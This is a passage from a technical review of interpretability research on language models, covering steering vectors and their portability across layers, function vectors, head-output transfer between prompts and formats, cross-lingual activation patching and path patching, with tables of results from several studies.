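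The main comparison used 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". Concepts with a higher peak accessibility were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. In Gemma-2-2B, the continent concept reached an accessibility of 0.411, and steering raised the probability of its chosen answer by up to 0.198. For sentiment, the figures were 0.131 and 0.019.

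Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with peak accessibility above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. Depth also contributes, because accessibility and steering effects both tend to increase in later layers. In a separate analysis of five broader groups of tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the correlation across layers was still 0.51 after controlling for depth.

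Very late layers work best. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, accessibility for those five groups was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Billa also tried to steer the model from London to Paris. With the vector for layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the vector for layer 13 didn't change the continuation. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including those where steering had no effect.

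According to Billa, steering works when the unembedding converts the vector into a high score for the chosen answer. The concept of whether a number is odd or even shows that accessibility is not sufficient for steering to work. Its accessibility peaked at 0.27, but applying the unembedding to the steering vector ranked "odd" below 13,000th among about 256,000 tokens, and steering had almost no effect.

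This may explain why the best layers here are so much later than in the Llama 2 experiment. A vector that increases the score of "Paris" can act directly on the output, without processing by later blocks. A sycophancy vector can't do this in a multiple-choice test, because the sycophantic answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. It must be added early enough for later blocks to combine it with the question.

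Billa uses each layer's own direction, so the London-to-Paris result doesn't show what would happen to a vector moved between layers. Adding the layer-22 vector at layer 13 would test this. The skip connection should carry the vector to layer 22, so a failure would suggest that the blocks in between had cancelled it or otherwise disrupted the computation. A success would mean that layer 13's own vector failed because of its direction, not because it was added at layer 13.

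### Variation between concepts and models

A good vector can look weak if it is tested at only one layer and one strength. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models. The concepts included apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. The most effective layers differed between concepts. Steering worked across a wide range of layers and strengths for some concepts but needed precise settings for others.

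A search over all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to come within 5% of its best result. Robertson and colleagues reduced this average to 8.2 by searching only the 15 layers where the difference between activations with and without the concept pointed most consistently in one direction at the end of the prompt. The narrower search gave noticeably worse results in 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

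A portability test therefore has to tune the moved vector as thoroughly as the native one. If a researcher tries 50 strengths for layer 20's own direction and only one for the direction from layer 10, the comparison unfairly favors the native direction. Using the same t for every concept is also risky, because the moved vectors could fail at layers where the native ones would fail too.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, also found that the location of concept-related layers differs greatly between models. They examined 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise. To find these layers, they measured how strongly tokens near the end of the prompt attended to an instruction that introduced the concept. The layers were mostly in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, towards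 the front of Llama-3.3-70B, and towards the back of two large Qwen2.5 models. A rule such as "steer halfway through the network" may therefore not work for all of these models.

The token position a vector comes from can matter just as much. In the 8B model, Davarmanesh and colleagues steered 74.5% of fears with vectors from one token in the marker that opens the model's turn, but only 10.3% with vectors from a token two positions later. For moods, the later token worked better, at 99.0% compared with 72.5%. A transfer between layers should therefore keep the source position fixed.

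Their steering experiments usually change many layers at once, with a different vector for each, which makes it hard to tell from the results whether a signal can be moved between layers. The skip connection carries every addition forward, so if the vectors point in similar directions, the total signal grows with each layer. If the same vector were added at ten layers, the residual stream after the tenth would contain ten times that vector, plus any changes in the blocks' outputs.

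### A new concept introduced at different depths

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used controls in *Where a New Concept Must Enter* that make it easier to distinguish the causes of failure. They studied BAGEL-7B-MoT, a 28-layer model that can both interpret and generate images. They gave invented names to 56 computer-rendered objects and tested whether the model could draw an object whose name it had never learned.

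Their method changes activations without changing any weights:

1. Run images of the object through the model and average the activations to get a vector for its appearance.
2. Run the name through the model as text and average the activations at its tokens.
3. Subtract the average across all the objects from both vectors, leaving what is specific to this object and this name.
4. Rotate the name's specific part until it points in the same direction as the object's, without changing its length.
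5. Make this change at the name's tokens when the prompt asks for "a photo of" the named object.

A separate image model then compared each drawing with pictures of 24 objects. Random guessing would score 0.042, and the unmodified model scored 0.039. Qiu and colleagues also trained the model's weights to make the name's activation match the object's at a chosen layer.

| Layer | Score after changing activations | Score after changing weights |
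|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | Not tested |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.602 |
| 7 | 0.584 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.366 | 0.800 |
| 14 | 0.040 | 0.808 |
| 21 | 0.033 | 0.352 |
| 27 | 0.039 | 0.115 |

The activation change works best at layer 7 and has no measurable effect from layer 14 onwards. The change is probably not too weak at the deep layers, because it stayed between 37% and 44% of the activation's length from layer 3 to layer 27. It is probably not too strong either, because a change a quarter of the size also failed there. When Qiu and colleagues used another object's appearance vector at equal strength, the score fell to zero because the model drew the wrong object. The effect is therefore specific to the object at the layers where the method works.

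The later failures most likely occur because the positions where the model generates the image no longer read the name's activation. They have to read it through attention, and they may have finished doing so by layer 14. This would also explain why writing into layer 14 fails even though half of the network comes after it.

Changing the weights works at deeper layers than editing the activation does, possibly because the new information enters before the layer being targeted. Training the model to match the object's activation at layer 14 can also change weights in earlier layers. Qiu and colleagues instead say the difference arises because training changes the computation at a site, whereas the activation edit only adds a fixed offset.

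The depth limit also depends on the task, so a signal may seem portable on one test of a concept and fail on another. From layer 0 to layer 10, the edited model chose the right name for a picture from four options 84–90% of the time, though its drawing score varied widely. But when it had to name the picture without options, it performed at chance on the first part of the name.

The activation edit also worked in Janus-Pro-1B, where the score peaked at 0.583 early in the network and fell to 0.135 by about halfway through. Two other models showed no clear improvement at any depth. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the object's appearance vector with the activation for a real word, such as "elephant", these models drew the corresponding object, with scores of up to 0.656 and 0.500. So the models had working readers and the edit was strong enough, but the appearance vector was in a form they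 couldn't use, a case of wrong coordinates. Both models represent images with codes designed for reconstructing small patches, and Qiu and colleagues think these codes don't identify the object as a whole.

These tests all recompute the edit for each layer, so they measure at which layers a suitable signal works, not whether one fixed vector works at several layers. But they do show a limit on what a moved vector could achieve. If a signal prepared for layer 14 fails there, the failure of one copied from layer 7 would not be evidence about whether the two layers encode the concept in the same way.

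### Transformation of an injected vector

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) come closest to directly comparing raw and mapped vectors. They fine-tuned seven language models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. To study how this works, they add a vector v for a concept such as "anger" after layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and measure how the activation at layer 41, the last layer, differs from an unsteered run.

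The difference is no longer simply v, because the layers in between respond to it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted an affine map that predicts the change at layer 41:

Δ₄₁ ≈ Av + b

They used 140 concepts to fit the matrix A and the offset b, then tested the prediction on 28 others.

| Prediction | Cosine with the actual change |
|---|---|
| Av + b | 0.85 |
| βv, which only changes the length | 0.44 |
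| b, the same vector for every concept | 0.31 |

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so 0.44 is the average similarity in direction between the injected vector and the change it causes 13 layers later. If v arrived intact, this would mean that the layers in between had added a perpendicular vector about twice as long as v.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested the map by injecting different vectors directly at layer 41 and measuring the probability that the model would report a detection. The mapped vector gave 0.503, almost the same as the normal steered run (0.502). The original vector gave 0.326 and random noise of the same length gave 0.309, both lower than an unsteered run. On this measure, mapped portability from layer 28 to layer 41 is close to 1, while copying the vector unchanged doesn't work.

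This is limited evidence about ordinary concepts, because the researchers had trained the model to detect steering and tested whether it did so, not whether its output became angrier. The fitted map seems to reproduce much of the model's answer to the detection question. When they applied the unembedding to the anger vector, mapping raised the score for "Yes" from −1.7 to 95.8 and lowered the score for "No" from about zero to −155.9. Only the final normalisation and unembedding remain by layer 41, so a vector that already contains the answer "Yes" would make the model give that answer.

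Attention appears to do much of this computation. For anger, the detection probability was 0.348 without steering and 0.723 with it. The probability in a steered run fell to 0.393 when the researchers held the attention outputs in layers 29 to 41 at their unsteered values. The skip connection still carried the injected vector to the end in that run, so the vector's presence there was not enough to trigger a detection.

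Fine-tuning may not have created the whole transformation. With the fine-tuned weights switched off, an affine map still predicted the change at layer 41 for new concepts, with a cosine of 0.79 compared with 0.83 for the trained model in the same analysis. But the two models' maps produce different directions, and injecting the original model's predicted change into the trained model did not trigger detection. A better test for an ordinary concept would use a model without this training and a target layer with several blocks after it. The researcher could then measure how much the raw, scaled and mapped vectors and the target layer's own direction each change the tone of the text.

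## Moving head outputs into other prompts and formats

Since a head's contribution is in the residual stream's coordinates, a researcher can record it in one prompt and add it to the stream in another. Most work of this kind moves a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, rather than a concept like sentiment. The results depend heavily on whether the researcher moves one head's output, the sum of several heads' outputs or the whole stream. Most of these experiments change the prompt but keep the site in the model fixed, so they don't test transfer between layers.

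### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it continues with "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the task to the end of such a prompt, and combined their outputs into a function vector:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's contribution at the last token.
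2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with one head's contribution replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Do this for every head, average the rise over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.
5. Add up the average contributions of the heads that remain.

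If ā_h is the average contribution of head h for the task, the function vector is

v = Σ ā_h, summed over the selected heads

Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. They then added v about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of prompts with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They counted only the words that each model gets right when it sees ten examples. Adding GPT-J's average stream at one layer, without selecting any heads, gave an accuracy of only 9.5%.

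The vector also works in prompts with different wording. Across 20 other templates, it raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

This procedure moves a signal from heads to the residual stream, and the heads don't need to be alike. Suppose head A writes (2, 0) and head B writes (0, 1). Their function vector is the sum, (2, 1). Adding it to the stream supplies both contributions, but head A still can't write (0, 1). In GPT-J, the procedure adds the sum for all ten heads at layer 9, so the contribution of any head in another layer enters the stream earlier or later than it normally would.

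Todd and colleagues also added the same vector at each layer in turn, changing only the layer between runs. The vector worked well in the early and middle layers, but its effect dropped sharply in the late ones. They conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. As with steering vectors, success at several earlier layers is weak evidence that those layers encode the signal the same way, and the late failure could be partly due to the strength at which the vector was added.

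A vocabulary test by Todd and colleagues supports their conclusion for some tasks. They built a second vector that favoured the same 100 output words as the antonym vector when they applied the unembedding to it. This substitute reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original, so the antonym vector must do more than favour a short list of words. For countries and capitals, the substitute reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so much of the original vector's effect may come from making the names of capitals more likely.

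### The same task in a different format

If a function vector represents "antonym" in general, it should hardly depend on whether the examples are open-ended or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, using seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English.

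They selected two sets of heads. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' procedure, averaging the effects over all the formats. For what they call Concept Vectors, they computed the cosine between a head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts, then ranked heads by how strongly these cosines correlated with whether the two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. Each kind of vector is the sum of the outputs of its top few heads.

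In all four models, the five best heads for one kind of vector are all different from the five best for the other. The two rankings overlap further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 heads are in the top 100 of both, while two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about 10.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation are nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within one question type, function vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they cover different relations. Concept Vectors group mainly by relation, though their average cosine similarity within a question type is 0.55.

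To test steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of English-to-French translation. Without steering, the models tend to continue translating. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability when the researchers added antonym vectors from different formats.

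| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou" (the starts of French antonyms), +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carries over the format of the prompts it was taken from, while the Concept Vector gives much the same result from every format. This example is favourable because the researchers tuned the strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts and used each vector's best layer. Across the seven relations, function vectors from matching prompts generally had larger effects than Concept Vectors. Concept Vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a function vector can start a task, while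 a Concept Vector can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. They leave open whether the heads behind the Concept Vectors feed into those behind the function vectors or only serve as a backup.

They also argue that the low cosines between formats rule out a shared linear code for the relation in the function-vector heads. That doesn't follow, because the cosines compare whole outputs, which include anything the heads write about the format. In the invented outputs below, the first two numbers record the format and the third records the relation.

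| Prompt | Output |
|---|---|
| Antonyms, open-ended | (10, 0, 1) |
| Antonyms, multiple choice | (0, 10, 1) |
| Synonyms, open-ended | (10, 0, −1) |

The two antonym outputs have a cosine of 0.01 and the two open-ended outputs have a cosine of 0.98, even though the third number represents the relation in the same way in both formats. Subtracting each format's average before comparing the vectors could show whether something similar happens in the real heads.

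Their patching results suggest that some task information does carry over between formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, they took single heads' average outputs from prompts in one format and put them into the same heads on scrambled prompts in another. This raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by up to 0.23 with outputs from multiple-choice prompts and up to 0.41 with outputs from French prompts. Outputs from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the correct multiple-choice answer by at most 0.02. The heads with the largest effects were often function-vector heads and never Concept Vector heads. A vector from one format can therefore help produce the correct answer in another even when the two formats' vectors are nearly perpendicular, at least when it is moved into open-ended English prompts.

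*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) compared more distant formats in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Yuan and Su expressed 18 reasoning patterns, such as modus ponens, as prose, mathematical notation and Python code. They replaced the residual stream at the last token of a text with the stream from the same pattern in another format. On average across layers, 65–73% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same when prose activations were moved into mathematics, but only 16–22% did when prose activations were moved into code. When they replaced only the ten directions that best separate the patterns, 90–96% of the output stayed the same.

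These scores measure compatibility rather than transfer, because the two texts share a pattern and a patch that did nothing would score 100%. Replacing ten directions out of thousands may preserve the output mostly because the change is so small. Replacing ten directions chosen for their large overall variance preserved less, at 60–74%, but that is probably a bigger change.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

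Quirke compared four kinds of evidence about attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using questions about arithmetic, number comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times. The best illustration is Qwen's clock arithmetic, where the model has to give the time some hours before or after a given time.

| Evidence | Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
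| Necessity | Set the heads' outputs to zero | Removing five heads lowers the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Read the type of question from the outputs of five selected heads | 77–91% accuracy across tasks |
| Ablation reversal | Remove a head, then restore its output in the same prompt | Restoring the leading head over the prompt repairs 0.82 of the damage |
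| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The source answer's log-probability rises by 1.209 |

In the last result, the patch moved the general context of the source prompt, not the operation of addition. It raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But Quirke also copied the head's output from a prompt with the same computation as the target, so that there was no different operation to transfer, and the source answer's log-probability still rose by 1.338, which makes it about 3.8 times as likely. Implausible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely.

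This head is in layer 0, the first layer of the model, so its input at each position is only the embedding of one token. Its output can reflect which words are in the prompt, but no earlier layer has processed those words, so the output probably contains little more than context.

The other heads that passed the repair test did no better.

| Model and task | Layer and head | Damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability |
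|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8, 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

In the Mistral comparison task, the patch narrowed the log-probability gap between the source answer and the correct one by 0.236, but a control with the same relation narrowed it by 0.279. None of the heads Quirke tested met all four criteria.

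The weaker criteria are not very selective. Quirke found that random heads from the same layers separated the question types at least as well as the selected heads. A head can also pass the necessity test for reasons unrelated to choosing an operation. Removing head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen damages arithmetic. Restoring it over the prompt repairs only 2% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repairs all of it, so this head seems to help the model as it produces the answer.

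One of Quirke's experiments moves a signal to a different layer as well as a different prompt. He isolated a few directions in the output of head 15 in layer 14 of Qwen that distinguish questions such as "largest" and "smallest", and added the corresponding signal to the stream at layer 18. The source answer's log-probability rose steadily with the strength of the addition, by up to 0.222. But the model's answer did not change in any of ten close cases, where a small effect might have been enough to change it. Controls with the same answer but a different computation could have effects of a similar size.

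### Positive controls and the limits of a negative result

A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a portable signal. Quirke checked this in Qwen by computing a function vector from worked examples and adding it to a comparison prompt that didn't specify which computation to perform. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite computation, the same vector left the success rate at zero.

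He also trained a two-layer transformer with four heads, from three random starting points, to add and subtract single digits and keep only the last digit of the result. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one had a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream. In that version, adding the difference in means raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94, while the most effective control vector of the same length reached 0.33. The other two versions had no strong signal of this kind, so they don't show whether the method can miss a signal that is present.

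These controls show that the method can detect a signal in the stream when the prompt doesn't specify a conflicting operation, or when a small model stores the signal compactly. Neither control tests a signal in the output of one attention head in a full-sized model whose prompt specifies a different operation. That test is much harder because the words "hours before" remain in the prompt, where every other head can still attend to them. If several heads pass on the operation, changing one of them may not affect the answer, even if its output contains a good copy of the signal.

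The full transfer test, with its matched controls, also covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task. Quirke didn't test transfers of feed-forward outputs or most combinations of heads, and the head transfers have no formal confidence intervals. The results are good evidence that a head can matter and have a readable output without that output being a reusable instruction, but weak evidence that the models contain no such instruction anywhere.

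A follow-up in Qwen used the stream instead of a head, which avoids some of these problems. The prompts asked for (a ± b) × c or (a ± b) + c, and Quirke added a vector that separates plus from minus. The model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts in each direction, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 10.9%, well below the 30% effect Quirke had set out to look for. However, in the multiplication version, the vector barely affected the model in one of the two directions. Quirke also had no known signal at that layer to check the method against, and the equivalent test in Llama failed before producing a result.

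### Concepts across languages

The strongest evidence that a signal can still work in a different prompt comes from translation. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations and a new word to translate. In one experiment, the task was to translate "book" from German to Italian in the source prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the target prompt. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer of the target prompt.

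| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The patch in the middle row changes the output language but not the concept. The model has apparently determined the output language by layer 12, but the word to translate reaches the last token only in later layers.

To change the concept without changing the language, Dumas and colleagues patched the stream at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through the last. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model's most likely output was "book" in Chinese.

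This result avoids the problem in Quirke's clock experiment. The correct answer to the source prompt is in Italian, so a patch that carried that prompt's general context should make the Italian word more likely. The Chinese word for "book" isn't the correct answer to either prompt, and the model can produce it only by combining the source prompt's concept with the other prompt's language.

Dumas and colleagues then tested whether the concept has a separate representation in each language. They averaged the activations for the same concept over five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages. Suppose the activation for language i is

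h_i = c + l_i

where c represents the concept and l_i the language. The average over five languages is c plus the average of the l_i, so the concept keeps its full strength. If each language instead had its own perpendicular direction for the concept, the average would contain each of them at only a fifth of its strength, and translation should get worse.

The average increased the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages didn't, so the improvement isn't just from averaging out random noise. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. For example, the German word "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but a language with a different word for each would show which one is meant. Such a vote can only help if the languages' signals add up in a form the rest of the model can use, so this explanation also requires a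 shared component.

They found the same gain in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. They also put the averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition instead of a translation. Llama 2 7B's definitions were then about as close to dictionary definitions as when they asked it to define the word directly, or closer. This held whether the activations came from translation prompts or from other definition prompts.

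The main translation test used only about 40 simple source concepts, and more abstract or culture-specific words might behave differently. It also gave every layer of the target run the activation from the same layer of the source runs. German and Chinese could therefore share one code at layer 10 and a quite different one at layer 20.

The translation results don't contradict Quirke's. Dumas and colleagues replaced the whole stream at a word over many layers, which removes almost every trace of the old concept from that position. Quirke changed only one or a few heads, so the rest of the model still had access to the original request. The two studies also moved different things, and the identity of a word may be easier to move than the choice of an operation.

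### Heads that matter for many relations

A set of heads can matter for many concepts even if no one has shown that their outputs can be moved into other prompts and formats. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studies how an irrelevant fact in the prompt distracts a model. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes "Tokyo" a more likely ending. Niu and colleagues had earlier found heads whose removal reduces this effect, and argued that different relations mostly depend on different heads.

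Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for 80 such heads for each of 19 relations, such as countries and their capitals or objects and their colours, and for another 80 using a mixture of all the relations. They scored each set by zeroing its heads' outputs and measuring how much of the model's lost preference for the correct answer returned. A score of 1 is full recovery, and higher scores mean the model favours the correct answer more than it did without the distraction. The mixed set scored 1.464 on average, the relation-specific sets 1.404, and 80 random heads −0.091.

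Zheng and Shi point out that 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set also appear in at least one relation's own set, but about 63 would appear by chance in at least one of 19 random sets of 80 drawn from the model's 1,024 heads. The average overlap with a single relation's set is much better evidence, at 32.8 heads compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Still, a set found on one relation works best on that relation, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. The main patterns also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

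Most of these tests remove heads, but one smaller test moves head outputs between prompts. On 100 prompts with a distraction, Zheng and Shi replaced the outputs of the 80 shared heads at the final token with the same heads' outputs on the prompt without the distraction. This restored 60.4% of the lost preference, compared with 6.5% for heads that the searches rarely selected. The heads' outputs therefore carry information about the distraction, and this result doesn't depend on setting outputs to zero, which is an artificial value. But each output went back into its own head, so the heads could all have different functions.

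### Changes of prompt and changes of site

| Experiment | What moves | Different prompt? | Different site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues, function vectors | Sum of head outputs | Yes | Yes, from heads to the stream |
| Opiełka and colleagues, steering | Sum of head outputs | Yes | Yes, from heads to the stream |
| Opiełka and colleagues, patching between formats | One head's average output | Yes | No |
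| Yuan and Su | Whole stream or ten directions | Yes | No |
| Quirke, repair | One head's output | No | No |
| Quirke, transfer between prompts | Output of one or more heads | Yes | No |
| Quirke, addition at layer 18 | Part of a head's output | Yes | Yes, from a head to a later layer |
| Dumas and colleagues | Whole stream at one token | Yes | No |
| Zheng and Shi, replacement | Outputs of 80 heads | Yes | No |

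Of these experiments, the layer-by-layer test of function vectors comes closest to isolating the site.

A researcher could keep the prompt fixed, set the output of one head in layer 10 to zero, and add its usual contribution directly to the residual stream after layer 20 instead. The operation and format would stay the same, and the contribution would already be in the residual stream's coordinates, so any change in the model's answer would have to come from the delay.

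## When a signal acts only along one route

If a researcher removes a head's contribution at layer 10 and adds it back after layer 20, the components in layers 11 to 20 no longer receive it. The model's answer may change if any of them used it. A signal is route-dependent if it affects the output through only some of the components that receive it. A signal copied to a new site can therefore fail because the components that use it don't receive it from there, even if both sites represent the concept in the same way.

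### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes an activation for every component that reads it, so it measures the total effect over all routes. Path patching changes the activation for one chosen reader only. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to trace how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. To test the route from head A to a later head B:

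1. Run the model on a source prompt and a target prompt, and store all the activations.
2. Run the target prompt again with A's output from the source prompt. Hold every other component between A and B at its stored target value, so that the change reaches B only through the skip connection.
3. Record the input that B receives.
4. Run the target prompt once more with A's original output, but give B the recorded input. Let everything after B respond normally.
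5. Compare the output with that of the original target run.

In step 4, every other reader of A sees its original output, so any change in the answer must come through B. Because the stream is a sum, B's new input is simply

x_B + o_A(source) − o_A(target)

where x_B is B's original input and o_A is A's output.

For example, suppose A writes 0 on the target prompt and 1 on the source prompt. Three later heads, B, C and D, receive this number. B adds three times the number to the output score y, C subtracts twice the number from y, and D's output doesn't depend on it.

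| Heads that receive the source value | Change in y |
|---|---|
| B, C and D (ordinary patching) | 1 |
| B only | 3 |
| C only | −2 |
| D only | 0 |

Ordinary patching misses most of the effect because the effects of B and C partly cancel. A probe on D's input would read the signal perfectly, although D doesn't use it. If a researcher adds the signal after B has run but before C, y changes by −2 instead of 1. The portability is then −2, even though the coding of the signal hasn't changed. In a real network, the effects of separate routes may not add up like this because later blocks are nonlinear.

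### One route in an arithmetic model

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, patched a single attention route in a task with a known formula. They trained three ten-layer transformers, from different random starting points, to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255/16 is 15.9, so the answer is 15. The models answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly.

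The formula suggests that the model computes B^D first and then the quotient N / B^D. Linear probes could read both at the token for D, with an R² of 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for the quotient. That token comes after N and B in the prompt, so its stream can contain information about all three numbers. Darade and Thorat tested whether the model uses the quotient at that token by patching what the answer positions read from the D token.

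The source prompt, or donor, had the same N and B as the target prompt, or recipient, but a different D. Darade and Thorat replaced the D token's layer 1 keys and values with the donor's, but only for the positions that produce the answer. All other positions used the original keys and values, and the D token's own stream didn't change.

| Model | Donor's answer | Recipient's original answer |
|---|---|---|
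| First | 81.13% | 13.58% |
| Second | 79.03% | 16.59% |
| Third | 42.72% | 45.18% |

The transfer was incomplete because the answer positions read D at several layers, and the unpatched layers still supplied the original value. Patching this route at every layer made the models give the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

The full-route patch never changed the models' answer when the donor differed only in N or only in B. If the answer positions had been using the quotient from the D token, a donor with a different N should have changed the answer. So the route carries the value of D, but the quotient at that token does not affect the answer through it.

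This doesn't show that the models never compute a quotient, because Darade and Thorat didn't work out what happens at the answer positions. A search for the attention routes that matter most found that N, B and D mostly reach those positions separately. Keeping about a fifth of the candidate connections preserved 93.40% accuracy. The quotient at the D token might be a by-product. Many of these quantities could already be decoded fairly well before training, so decoding them well afterwards is weak evidence that the models learned to use them.

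### Copying an answer or recombining its parts

When a patch produces the donor's answer, the activation may have contained either the finished answer or an intermediate fact that the recipient run then used. Darade and Thorat ruled out a finished answer on the route they tested by using donors with a different N, because a finished answer would have carried over too.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) build this distinction into their central test. Their example question is "Where is the football?"

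| Prompt | Holder of the football | Locations |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jeff | Jeff in the room, Bill in the hospital |
| Donor | Bill | Bill in the kitchen |

The researchers move an internal message about the holder from the donor run to the recipient run. If the message has no effect, the answer is still "room". If it contains the donor's finished answer, the answer becomes "kitchen". If it identifies Bill, and the model combines this with the recipient's locations, the answer becomes "hospital". If Bill had been in the kitchen in both prompts, the last two cases would have given the same answer.

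He and Wu mainly tested their own language model, which has 6.9 million parameters. Its modules can exchange information only through a shared message. This design comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes. With the transplanted message, the model gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it.

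The message works by changing the receiving module's queries to its own memory. Restoring the original queries while leaving the donor's message in place undid the patch's effect in 2,047 cases. Installing only the new queries, with the original message, reproduced the effect, also in 2,047 cases.

An ordinary patch can be misleading because it can have the same effect in two models that work differently. This happened with two models that had the same architecture but different training data. When copying and recombining predicted the same answer, both models switched to it every time. When the predictions differed, one model copied the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512.

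Ablation can also miss a route that the model uses. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules. Setting the shared message to zero made only 22 and 6 of 512 answers wrong, so the message looked almost unnecessary. But a donor's message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the recombined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for noise of matched size.

Most of this evidence comes from small models built for the purpose. He and Wu used an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and moved the representation of a name that the model later had to look up in a table of codes. This raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, a clear but far from complete effect.

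### Attention and memory in hybrid models

Hybrid language models replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This makes it easier to see which route a signal takes. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) uses questions that require the model to look up an intermediate name. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, "Alice" is the key that leads from the ball to "garden".

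They copied the residual stream at the last token from a donor prompt to the same layer of a recipient prompt. In their example, the donor places Alice in the office. The recipient places Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, with Bob in the row where the donor gives Alice's location. An output of "office" would mean that the copied stream already contained the answer, "garden" would mean that it contained the key ("Alice"), and "kitchen" would suggest that it contained a pointer to the row. The head tests used arbitrary keys and numbers instead of names and places.

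Nemotron-H has 52 layers, four of which are attention layers. The effect of the key increases up to the input of layer 40, the last attention layer. After that layer the effect collapses, and the model gives the donor's answer. A probe can still read the key at that point, but no attention heads remain that could use it.

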